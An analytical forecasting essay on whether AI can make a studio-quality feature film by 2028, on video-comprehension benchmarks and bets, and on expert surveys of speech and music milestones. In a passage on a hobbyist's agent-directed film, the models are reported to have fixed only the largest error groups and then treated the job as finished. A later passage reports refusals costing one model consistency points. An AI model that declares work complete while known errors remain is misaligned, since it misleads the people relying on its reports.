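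The sorting is harder than it sounds. If p is the share of generated clips that are good, g the chance that the checker accepts a good clip and b the chance that it accepts a bad one, then:

share of accepted clips that are good = pg / (pg + (1 − p)b)

The table assumes a checker that accepts 90% of good clips. It shows the largest share of bad clips the checker can accept if 99% of the clips in the film are to be good. The costs are based on Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash's price of $0.07 per second.

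| Generated clips that are good | Bad clips the checker may accept | Clips generated for a two-hour film | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1 in 5,400 | 13,200 | $27,700 |
| 13% | 1 in 740 | 2,030 | $4,300 |
| 50% | 1 in 110 | 530 | $1,100 |

A film studio could easily afford the cost in every row. The checker is the difficult part, because with a weak video model it has to catch nearly every fault. It also has to judge whether a clip fits the story and the clips around it, which is much harder than spotting a hand with six fingers.

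FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasting systems, considered in mid-2026 whether AI would make a full-length film from a text prompt by 1 January 2028. The film had to run at least 90 minutes, with a coherent plot, consistent characters, good pacing and professional sound, and be made without human curation. FutureSearch called meeting all these conditions together "highly improbable". It noted that the leading models still made clips of 8 to 20 seconds, that the AI feature films released so far had needed thousands of generations and heavy editing by people, and that companies earn more from tools for filmmakers than they would from replacing filmmakers. But it saw a real possibility that a major laboratory would internally build an agent that writes, generates and assembles a film, and show the result without releasing the system.

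Multiplying the probabilities of each required ability can easily give too low a forecast. If a film needs five abilities, each with a 70% chance of being ready in time, multiplying gives 17%. That is correct only if the abilities are independent. A better language model would improve the script, the shot list and the checking at once. In the extreme case where all five abilities arrive together, the chance is 70%.

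Some conditions have little to do with the technology. Somebody has to build the system and prove in time that it works, and Alexander has to like the film. If each of those has a 70% chance once the abilities exist, a price of 32% implies a 65% chance that the abilities will exist by early 2028 (0.32 / 0.49). That is high given how AI films turned out in 2026. One trader recalled that Alexander had put the chance of a Yes at about 2% when he made the prediction, and had warned that he would not go out of his way to accept a film.

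Optimists reply that videos get easier to extend as they get longer. A trader on Manifold argued that going from a tenth of a second to a full second requires learning a lot about physics, while going from one hour to two requires very little. In Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming*, Tianwei Yin, who helped develop the video generator CausVid, expected systems to reach five minutes within about a year and an hour not long after, by combining existing techniques. But a film also needs a plot that prepares in the first act for what happens in the last, and a model could keep a face the same for two hours without producing one.

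The evidence on plots is mostly old. In early 2024 a commenter on Astral Codex Ten described spending several weeks trying to get a decent detective story out of GPT-4. The model's outlines had too little detail for clues and red herrings. When asked to repair one scene, it often missed how the change affected the others. It couldn't retell the first *Harry Potter* story with even half of the causal links intact. Language models have improved a lot since then and may no longer fail in these ways.

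### An agent that directed twelve models

In July 2026 a hobbyist tried to turn William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland* into a film using something close to Alexander's pipeline, and described the attempt in *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the storyboard, ran the other models and reviewed their work. Eleven more models supplied a second opinion, reference pictures, narration, music and video. Most of the video came from versions of Google's Veo 3.1.

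The result runs for just under 108 minutes, and its maker calls it a failure. Fable had enough agency to supervise hours of video generation and fix software errors without help, but it had a poor sense of time. Its first storyboard for a feature film came to only 49 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed it without flagging the length. Fable also put too much action into eight-second shots and wrote 30 seconds of narration for 40 seconds of footage.

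Regenerating clips helped less than the simple calculation suggests, because attempts at the same shot were not independent. Shots that failed the first time were much more likely to fail again. If Veo can only draw the novel's swine-creatures as ordinary pigs, ten attempts are little more likely to succeed than two. The film uses 849 of the 6,358 clips generated, or 13%. At $0.10 per second, the finished footage would have cost $645 and all the generated footage $5,146.

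The checking was unreliable too. When a clip was mediocre, Fable had trouble identifying whether its instructions or the video model was at fault. The maker watched each cut and wrote about 400 lines of comments. The models fixed the biggest groups of errors and then treated the job as finished, so the maker found the same mistakes again on the third or fifth viewing. With that much human feedback, the film would not have counted as a response to a single prompt even if it had been good.

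Viewers thought most scenes were physically plausible but often couldn't tell why anything was happening. In one scene a man drinks from a bottle, drops it, and eats the glass, which has turned into a cookie. Characters also admire a waterfall while facing away from it. One viewer pointed to 20-minute anime episodes that a single person had assembled with ByteDance's Seedance 2, and found them much better. The hobbyist wasn't sure whether the difference came from the extra human guidance or the better video model.

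The hobbyist worked alone on a small budget, mostly using a video model that was no longer the best available. A well-funded laboratory could do much better, and language models have improved since. Higgsfield's October service, in which GPT-6 Astra coordinates the tools, already makes videos of up to ten minutes. The hobbyist expects all of these problems to be solved by the end of 2027, which would leave almost no time to make the film before Alexander's deadline.

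### The AI features of 2026

Feature-length AI films are older than the current video models. Hooroo Jackson's *DreadClub*, an animated film from July 2024, cost $405 and took its maker about six months. The AI films of 2026 had larger budgets and reached festivals and ordinary cinemas.

| Film | First shown | Length | Reported cost | Human contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Hell Grind* | May 2026 | 95 min | under $500,000 | script, direction and editing by a team of 15 |
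| *Dreams of Violets* | mid-2026 | 75 min | about $2,000 | two first-time filmmakers |
| *The Cully Hill Boys* | August 2026 | 110 min | $2 million | professional screenwriter; licensed likenesses of celebrities |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | October 2026 | | $1.5 million | |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | December 2026 | | | about 31 people for a year; human voices and music |

*Hell Grind*, a fantasy about four thieves who open a portal to the underworld, has the best-documented production. Higgsfield made it to show what its platform could do. The makers told Screen Daily that the first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations to produce 253 finished shots, an average of about 64 attempts per shot. Higgsfield's chief executive compared the process to a slot machine and said some shots with several characters needed hundreds of attempts. Production took about two weeks, but the filmmakers had worked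 on the idea and script for years.

The A.V. Club, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that prompts averaged 3,000 words and produced about 15 seconds of video each. At that rate, 25 minutes of video would need 100 prompts, or 300,000 words, even if every prompt had worked the first time. Alexander's example prompt has about ten words. Critics were still unimpressed. World of Reel found the first 20 minutes more like a tech demo than a film, with jittery motion and awkward action.

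*The Cully Hill Boys*, also from Higgsfield, is the longest film in the table. Production took four weeks, and half the budget went on AI tokens. Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) calls the writing its strongest point and credits the human screenwriter. The acting is weaker, and one character reacts far too calmly to a violent beating. According to Fstoppers' *AI Studio Made Its Own Odyssey*, viewers had a similar complaint about the teaser for a version of the *Odyssey* by the director of *Dreams of Violets*, finding the dialogue stilted and the faces without inner life. The sceptics' point about performances therefore still held to some extent in 2026, even though the pictures had improved a great deal.

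*Dreams of Violets* and *Gods Don't Give Gifts* probably had the best reception. The Tribeca Festival in New York accepted *Dreams of Violets*, by the brothers Ash and Pooya Koosha. In PetaPixel's *A Feature-Length AI-Generated 'Live Action' Movie Is Premiering at Tribeca* (2026), a man who helped promote the film says that a prominent figure in independent cinema watched it without realising that AI had made the images. This is only an anecdote, and selection by a festival doesn't show that a film looks like a studio film.

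*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film by Zack London, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December. AI generated every image, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that actors voiced every part and that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. If all 31 team members did so for 50 weeks, the film took 93,000 hours of human work. London said he hadn't simply "clicked a button". The Motion Picture Academy nevertheless ruled the film ineligible for the animation Oscar, because its rules define animation as a human craft. *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) describes the first reviews as mixed. A wide release is due on 22 January 2027.

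A skilled team with a year, real actors and the video models of 2026 got mixed reviews. For the question to resolve Yes, an AI has to do at least as well about a year later from a sentence or two of instructions. This could still happen, since the best models might quickly take over most of that work once they can judge video properly. But given these films, 32% looks too high.

### The closure of Sora

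OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. It shut down the app and website on 26 April and scheduled developer access to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) mentioned the company's focus and growing demand for computing power. The Sora research team would continue "world simulation research" for robotics. Traders also shared a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman had told staff the company would wind down all its products based on video models.

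Falling popularity probably contributed to the shutdown. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) reports that the app passed a million downloads, reportedly faster than ChatGPT had, but had dropped out of the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the United States by January. There is less evidence of a technical dead end. TechInformed (2026) notes that OpenAI gave developers longer clips and higher resolution on 12 March and added an editor to the app a week later. OpenAI probably would not have kept improving Sora until five days before the announcement if it had lost faith in the technology.

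Traders on Manifold sold after the closure. One bought 1,500 mana of No shares, and another admitted they might have pushed the price down too hastily. Terminator2 called the closure "a major negative signal", because the company best placed to solve the problem had decided that video wasn't worth the computing power. Others blamed running costs or legal risk, and one pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said it would stop researching video models. The price was 26% in mid-April and had recovered to 32% by June. It had been 38% in May 2025, but that was too long before the closure to show how much of the fall the closure caused.

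Closing the product didn't remove OpenAI's ability to make video, because it still has the model and the people who built it. Alexander's question requires only that a suitable AI exists, whereas a criterion such as "OpenAI sells a video generator" would have changed from Yes to No in 2026 without any change in what the model could do. Other companies continued with video generation, and by December many of their models ranked above Sora 2 Pro on Arena.

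The closure matters more for the pace of later progress. OpenAI was one of few companies with the money and the language models to build an automatic film studio, and losing a competitor reduces the pressure on the others. The hobbyist who made the July film thought video was advancing more slowly than had seemed likely in January, because the leading laboratories had stopped competing over it. Google kept competing, releasing Gemini Omni in May and two updates by November. Both the traders' first reaction and the partial recovery were reasonable.

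### Questions that change one clause

Several other forecasts keep the AI-made film and change the standard it has to meet.

| Question | Standard | Forecast | Date and number of forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander's question | big-budget studio film | 32% for early 2028 | June 2026, 4,463 |
| Low-quality film (Manifold) | a famously bad film | 68% for 2028 | September 2024, 205 |
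| Critically acclaimed film (Metaculus) | praise from critics | median July 2030 | March 2025, 100 |
| Box-office success (Manifold) | $100 million in ticket sales | 11% for 2025–2027 | February 2026, 4 |

The low-quality market uses *The Room*, a cult drama notorious for its bad acting and writing, as its standard. The AI's film needs a minimally coherent plot and must not be too painful to watch to the end. In 2024 one trader listed seven tools that could already be used in sequence to make such a film, from script to background music, over a couple of weeks. Another replied that running them separately by hand didn't count. By July 2026 an agent could run such tools itself, so the low-quality film looks much closer than the studio film.

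Traders thought the two milestones were closer together. One of them remarked that the market on a low-quality film was trading at almost twice the price of Alexander's market on a studio-quality one. Any AI that can make a studio-quality film can also make a bad one, so dividing the smaller price by the larger gives the chance that AI will manage a studio-quality film if it manages a bad one, which is a little over 50%. This seems far too high, because a director, a cast and several hundred technicians are paid mostly for the difference in quality between *The Room* and a good *Star Wars* film.

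Manifold's *When will the first completely AI-made feature-length movie be released* settles most of the arguments about Alexander's wording. The film must run for at least 90 minutes and match a 2022 Hollywood production with a budget of over $100 million. A survey of 100 randomly chosen people can decide disputes about quality. An AI must write any script and produce all the images and sound from a prompt of at most 2,048 characters. No human may join the shots together or choose the best take, but the makers may show several finished films to focus groups and release the favourite. The film must also reach paying audiences, so a laboratory demonstration would not count. The voices in *Gods Don't Give Gifts* are enough to disqualify it.

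Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film* (2023) had quartiles at July 2027 and December 2035. Forecasters thus gave about a 25% chance to an acclaimed film by the summer of 2027, when Manifold's traders were giving 38% to a studio-quality one by early 2028. That gap looks small, because critics dislike plenty of big-budget films and acclaim ought to be clearly harder to achieve. In March 2025 the forecast also still had 4.4% on dates before 2024, so part of the 25% was on dates that had already passed.

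Manifold's box-office question, *Will an AI-generated movie become the first major box office success*, requires AI to generate at least 99% of the script and core creative content and 95% of the images. The market has only four traders, so its prices mean very little. They imply an 11% chance for 2025–2027 and a 9% chance for 2028–2030, although the technology should be better in the later period. Audiences may be a bigger obstacle to box-office success than the technology. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that *Sanxingdui: Future Past* had taken in about $180,000 by late October, against a budget of $1.5 million. It would have had to sell more than 500 times as many tickets to reach $100 million.

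## Understanding video: benchmark forecasts and the film-comprehension test

A model that can't make a good film might still be able to follow one, though that takes more than accepting video as input. Forecasters have tried to define this kind of understanding with benchmark scores and with questions like those you might ask a friend after a film. The best-documented benchmark forecast was accurate but had little to do with frontier models. The film-comprehension test, which uses such questions, would be much more informative but has no result yet.

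### Short clips of hand actions

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a company that rewards people for accurate predictions. One was Something-Something V2, a collection of about 220,000 clips, each a few seconds long, in which people do simple things with everyday objects. For each clip, a program has to choose one of 174 descriptions, such as "pushing something from left to right". Its score is the percentage of clips it gets right.

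The descriptions deliberately leave out the object, so recognising it isn't enough to identify the right description. A frame of a hand on a cup fits dozens of descriptions, and a clip of someone opening a drawer can contain nearly the same frames as a clip of someone closing it, in reverse order. A high score therefore requires some grasp of movement, though only of a narrow range.

The forecasters predicted the best score on 30 June 2022 and on the same date in each of the next three years. These were the results for the first year:

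| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Within the 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something-Something V2 | recognise actions in short clips | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low | yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | recognise images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high | yes |
| MMLU | answer exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low | no |
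| MATH | solve competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low | no |

The video forecast had the smallest error of the four benchmark forecasts. If the 90% intervals were well calibrated and the benchmarks independent, two or more of the four results would fall outside their intervals only about 5% of the time. So the forecasters were probably overconfident in general, but not about video.

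The most likely reason is that video researchers had been improving specialised networks in small steps, so extending the trend worked well. MATH, by contrast, was new in 2021, with a best score of 6.9%, and language models were about to improve very quickly. Timing also mattered, because Google published its score of 50.3% on the day that settled the forecasts. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high instead of far too low.

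The forecasters also had little reason to work hard. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, shared among 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person for each year's question.

Steinhardt's scoring for 2023 covered only mathematics and knowledge. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, and the MMLU result was again far above the range Hypermind's forecasters expected. Video recognition seems to have improved much more slowly. In an undated table on the leaderboard site Wizwand, the best score on the validation clips of Something-Something V2 is 79.8%. If that is comparable with the 2022 result, the record rose by only 4.5 points. But Wizwand keeps at least six lists for this dataset, with top scores from 74.7% to 86.1%, so anyone settling a later forecast would need to know which list to use.

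Even a perfect forecast of these scores would not have helped much in predicting frontier models. Researchers usually train a network on the dataset's labelled clips before testing it. Such a network can become very good at telling "opening" from "closing" without being able to explain why someone in a film closed the door.

### Following a film

Marcus, the critic of Alexander's image bet, has proposed a test much closer to ordinary viewing. In 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person in every area, by 2029. Marcus (2022) offered to bet him $100,000 against it. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five tasks that Marcus had compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The first was to watch films and explain accurately what was happening, including who the characters were and what motivated them. Others joined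 Marcus and raised his side's stake to $500,000, but Musk did not respond at the time.

Marcus later found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. For the film task, an AI has to watch a mainstream film it has never seen, without reading reviews, and then meet several requirements:

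- It follows the plot twists and knows when to laugh.
- It can summarise the film without spoilers and without inventing anything.
- It can answer questions about the characters, their conflicts and motivations, and how these change.

This is stricter than the first task of 2022 because it involves humour, an unfamiliar film and a ban on invention. The ban on reviews matters because a model could otherwise repeat what critics and fans had written. For the same reason, the film would have to come out after the model's training data ends.

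A panel that both men accept will decide, and it may take months and consult anyone it likes. The judges are supposed to ask whether each task is feasible with modest resources, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. An AI can therefore pass a task even if no company sells a product for it. Brundage can't win with ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

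"Knows when to laugh" will probably be the hardest part to judge. The panel could have the model mark the funny moments and compare them with the laughter in a recording of a cinema audience. But people laugh at different things, and a model could do fairly well by marking every punchline in the script.

Brundage stakes $20,000 against $2,000 from Marcus. Taken at face value, those odds are worth accepting only if the chance of winning is above:

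20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 91%

They are weaker evidence of Brundage's beliefs than they look, because both men have promised to donate their full amount whoever wins, and the result decides only who chooses the charity.

The Metaculus forecast for *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Brundage's chance of winning far below 91%. The same page showed forecasts on related questions. Manifold had a market on the 2022 challenge's second task, which is about novels.

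| Event | Forecast | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus wins the bet with Brundage (Metaculus, 54 forecasters) | 83% | January 2025 |
| AI manages at least three of the 2022 tasks before 2030 (Metaculus) | 96% | January 2025 |
| AI can read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030 (Metaculus) | 99% | January 2025 |
| The same, by the end of 2029 (Manifold, 116 traders) | 96% | April 2025 |

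Forecasters expected Marcus to win one bet and lose the other, but the two forecasts are compatible because Brundage has two years less and needs AI to complete a much harder set of tasks. Three of the ten tasks require AI to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement. Only seven tasks remain without these, so Brundage needs at least one of the three to win. Marcus could still win even if AI understood every film ever made, so we can infer almost nothing about film comprehension from the 83% forecast.

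The forecasts on novels are a better guide. A film is probably harder than a novel, because the model first has to extract the story from pictures and sound, so 96% to 99% is best treated as a rough upper limit for the film task by 2030. The creator of Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, not Marcus, decides how the market resolves. One trader there worried that a chatbot could pass by absorbing study guides and term papers, which the later rule about unseen films is meant to prevent.

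*On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes Marcus as hoping to see whether Astra could make progress on the ten tasks. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. For films, this may mean only that nobody has run a proper test, whereas the bet depends on whether an AI could pass.

### Answering without watching

A model can answer many questions about a film without seeing it. In an older version of the test, a program had to watch any television show or YouTube video and answer questions such as why a character in *Breaking Bad* considered having another killed. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if the program was allowed to transcribe the speech, a good language model could answer from the transcript. This would fail for silent films and films with little speech, such as *Flow*, but would probably work for most mainstream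 films, the kind Marcus and Brundage chose.

Benchmarks have the same problem. Video-MME, from 2024, has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos, some of them an hour long. In the benchmark's original tests that year, adding subtitles raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 75% to 81% overall, and from 67% to 77% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Those scores are too old to show how well current models do, but the effect of the subtitles suggests that part of what looks like better understanding of video in newer scores can be better reading.

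Guessing adds to this. Suppose that a model can answer a share b of the questions from the wording or general knowledge alone. On the others, it understands the video well enough with probability v, and otherwise guesses among four options:

score = b + (1 − b) × (v + (1 − v) / 4)

If b is 50% and the score is 80%, v is only 47%, so a model that seems to understand four videos in five would understand fewer than half of those it needs to watch. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions with no video, with subtitles only, with silent pictures only, and with everything. OpenAI used the same idea when it tested CharXiv without the images.

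Newer tests make it harder for a model to answer from memory. HyperAI describes a 2026 benchmark in which more than 80% of the videos date from 2025 or later, and nearly 40% from after October 2025. Its easiest level tests counting, recognising things and matching sound to pictures. The middle level tests movement, order and cause, and the hardest tests stories, social situations and the physical world. A score on the hardest level would be much closer to what Marcus's test measures than an average over all three levels.

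The 2025 Short-Films 20K competition used amateur short films, which critics are unlikely to have reviewed, and asked open-ended rather than multiple-choice questions. According to PulseAugur's *SF20K competition shows narrative understanding, not model size, is key*, 22 teams entered. Systems that divided a film into shots and worked in several stages did better than those that only sampled frames, and subtitle quality made a significant difference. So results can depend on the software around a model as well as on the model itself. GPT-4.1-nano marked the answers, and a language model this small may accept a fluent but wrong account of a character's motives.

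At Gemini's default settings, a two-hour film comes to about 2.2 million tokens, more than twice the capacity of a model with a one-million-token context window. The film fits at low resolution, but at one frame per second the model still receives only one in 24 of its frames. That is usually enough to see who is in a room, but it may miss a glance or a hand slipping something into a pocket, and plot twists often depend on such details.

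Ren proposed a forecast that shows the difficulty well. Will an AI, by the end of 2026, be able to determine "highly reliably" from video whether a chess player has broken the touch-move rule? Under this rule, a player who deliberately touches a piece has to move it. If a touch lasts d seconds and the model receives f frames per second at regular intervals, the chance that at least one frame shows the touch is:

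d × f, up to a maximum of 1

At one frame per second, a touch lasting half a second has a 50% chance of appearing in a frame. Reasoning can't recover a touch that no frame shows, and a transcript won't help either, since chess players rarely talk during a game. Google's "agentic" mode could help if the model can tell which moments need a higher frame rate.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Choosing better frames would not be enough if models misread the frames they receive. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. None involves video or sound, but 316 come with a still image. One of these shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

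The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. The researchers kept only originals that at least three out of four people solved and that had tripped up at least one of five earlier models. They then gave every question to each model six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

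Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For six right answers the result is 1, for five it is 1/3, and for four it is 1/15. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a group gives the chance that the model gets all 16 answers right. A single mistake in 24 attempts leaves the group's ordinary accuracy at 96% but cuts its consistency score to 33%.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right | All 16 right, mathematics and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
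| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% | 87.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

The top five models score between 96% and 98% on one try, but average only 86% when all 16 answers have to be right. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The largest groups are misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Kelly and colleagues used a language model to sort the errors, so these shares are approximate, though a second model gave almost the same figure for perception.

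More thinking time hardly improves AI models' vision. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. People, by contrast, do best on vision questions and worst on mathematics and language. This helps explain why leading models still miscount mugs even though, as Kelly and colleagues mention, AI can produce a formal proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which is close to the proof task in Brundage's bet.

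The mistakes are partly systematic. If each answer from GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time, not 92.4%. Its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency comes from questions that a model failed six times out of six. Asking again or taking a majority vote would not fix those. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

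In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, ignoring a changed detail. A model watching a remake could make a similar mistake by describing the plot of the original.

These results don't show that people would be more consistent. On the retained originals, people were right 90.8% of the time on one try, which is below the top models. Nobody tested them on the variants or repeated the questions. The selection was also unfavourable to AI, since each original was one that an earlier model had got wrong. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished. Most of the images came from Google's own generator. The exam is therefore good evidence of where models make mistakes, but it doesn't show how often they make them in everyday use.

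When a forecast depends on one score, the choice of measure can decide the answer. One example is the question "Will any model score at least 95% on Humanity's First Exam by the end of November 2026?" Six models pass if scored on one try, but none passes if scored on consistency, which requires all 16 answers to be right. A forecaster who said 90% would have a Brier score of 0.01 under the first rule and 0.81 under the second. The gap between models also depends on the measure. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on consistency. Refusals, which count as failures here and on SuperCLUE, account for about 4 points of its shortfall in consistency.

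Separate scores avoid some of this. Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) report on a 2025 video-perception contest with five tracks, so a model's strength in one task did not obscure its weakness in another. The film test gives a single verdict, and its wording comes close to requiring consistency, because a summary fails if it contains anything that didn't happen. If a summary makes 20 statements and each has an independent 97% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole summary is correct is only 54%. With three films, the chance that all three summaries are correct is 16%, but the chance that at least one is correct is 90%. Marcus and Brundage left the number of films and attempts to the judges.

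## Speech and songs: expert surveys and chart questions

Since 2016, machine-learning researchers have answered four surveys about when AI would reach milestones such as transcribing speech, reading aloud like a voice actor and writing a hit song. Their forecasts for speech look about right or a little late. Their forecasts for songs are harder to judge, because a song can be good enough for the charts and never reach them. Forecasting sites avoid this problem by asking about actual chart positions, but a song's position depends on marketing, listeners and the chart's rules as well as on AI.

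### The surveys and their milestones

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in May and June 2016. Seven of their 32 tasks involve sound or video:

- **Transcription:** transcribe speech in a variety of accents, in a noisy place, as well as a typical person
- **Voice actor:** turn a written passage into a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's
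- **Top 40:** compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output it as an audio file
- **Artist imitation:** produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift
- **New angle:** see a short video of a scene, build a 3D model of it, and make a realistic video from a substantially different angle
- **New language:** translate speech in a new language after learning it only from films with subtitles in that language
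- **Phone banking:** serve bank customers by phone as well as human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans"

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated four of these in a 2019 survey, published in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reran the 2016 survey with few changes, but its published summary has no medians for individual tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked about all seven again in October 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

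| Task | 2016 median | 2019 median | 2023 median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcription | 2024 | 2025 | 2033 or earlier |
| Voice actor | 2025 | 2023 | 2033 or earlier |
| Top 40 | late 2027 | 2028 | 2033 or earlier |
| Artist imitation | 2027 | not asked | 2028 or earlier |
| New angle | 2028 | not asked | 2033 or earlier |
| New language | 2026 | not asked | 2033 or earlier |
| Phone banking | 2024 | 2026 | 2033 or earlier |

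The 2023 column gives upper limits. In the 2023 report, the chance of a convincing artist imitation by 2028 is 50% or more, and none of the tasks expected to take longer than ten years involves sound or video. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved one year earlier on average.

### How the surveys turn answers into a date

Half of the respondents get fixed-probability questions, which ask in how many years the chance will be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed-years questions, which ask for the chance within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person gives three points. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to those points, then average the curves across people. If three people put the chance by 2028 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the group's chance is 50%, so 2028 is the median date.

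The two kinds of question should give the same result, but they don't. These are the median answers from 2016, as Zhang and colleagues report them:

| Task | Fixed probability: years until a 50% chance | Fixed years: chance within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcription | 10 | 70% |
| Voice actor | 10 | 50% |
| Top 40 | 10 | 28% |
| Phone banking | 6 | 40% |

The typical person in the fixed-probability group said ten years for transcribing speech, matching a voice actor and writing a hit, which looks more like a round number than three separate forecasts. The fixed-years group put the tasks in a sensible order. In 2019 the two groups differed even more on the Top 40 song. The fixed-probability group's median was five and a half years for a 50% chance, while the fixed-years group's median was a 15% chance after five years.

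The method of combining the curves matters even more. Zhang and colleagues preferred to take the median of the curves' two parameters, shape and scale, because there is evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts and it is less sensitive to outliers. The average wait under a gamma distribution is:

average wait = shape × scale

If three forecasters have shapes of 5, 1 and 6 and scales of 2, 10 and 3, their average waits are 10, 10 and 18 years. The median shape is 5 and the median scale is 3, which gives the group an average wait of 15 years, a figure none of them predicted.

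For the same 2016 answers on the Top 40 song, averaging the curves gives a median date of late 2027, while the parameter method gives late 2038, eleven years later. The choice of method also affects the paper's finding that researchers had become more optimistic about a Top 40 song by 2019. The date moved almost eight years earlier, to 2031, with the parameter method, but stayed at about the start of 2028 with averaged curves. The paper's significance tests showed no clear difference for this task, so the shift may not be real.

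The wording had also changed. In 2016, a task counted once it was "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2019, someone had to have achieved it and made it public, and the song had to actually reach the Top 40 rather than just be good enough to reach it. If respondents gave the same date for a harder task, that would suggest they were slightly more optimistic.

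| Survey | Researchers contacted | Responses | Response rate | Answers per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 24 to 52 |
| 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | about 37 |
| 2022 | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% | |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | about 250 |

In the 2019 survey, only 25 people forecast when AI would produce a Top 40 song, 14 of them in the fixed-probability group. The middle half of those 14 answers ranged from 3.5 to 20 years. With so few answers, a 95% interval for the true median is roughly as wide as that range. The 2023 survey had about six times as many answers per task as the 2016 survey, which reduces sampling error by a factor of about 2.5.

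A larger sample doesn't correct for people who never reply. If 15% of researchers respond and put the chance of a milestone at 50% on average, while the other 85% would have said 30%, the true average is 33%. The survey teams looked for such a bias and found no sign of a large one. In 2016 and 2019, however, they mostly compared backgrounds, such as region and citations, and people with similar careers can still disagree about AI.

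### Which milestones AI has reached

Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 forecasts in February 2023 and judged that AI had publicly reached 10 of the 32 milestones. The forecasts' overall Brier score was 0.21. Of the seven tasks above, he counted transcription and the new angle as met. His method gave all seven a 10% chance of being feasible by then, so their score is:

(2 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.01) / 7 = 0.24

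This is barely better than always saying 50%. The researchers had been slightly too cautious about the two tasks that AI reached first.

Much has changed since then. The definition of "feasible" is also broad, since a task can count as feasible up to a year before anyone does it, and even if nobody ever does.

| Task | February 2023 (Levermore) | Late 2026 | What remains arguable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
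| Transcription | met | met | how much noise, which accents |
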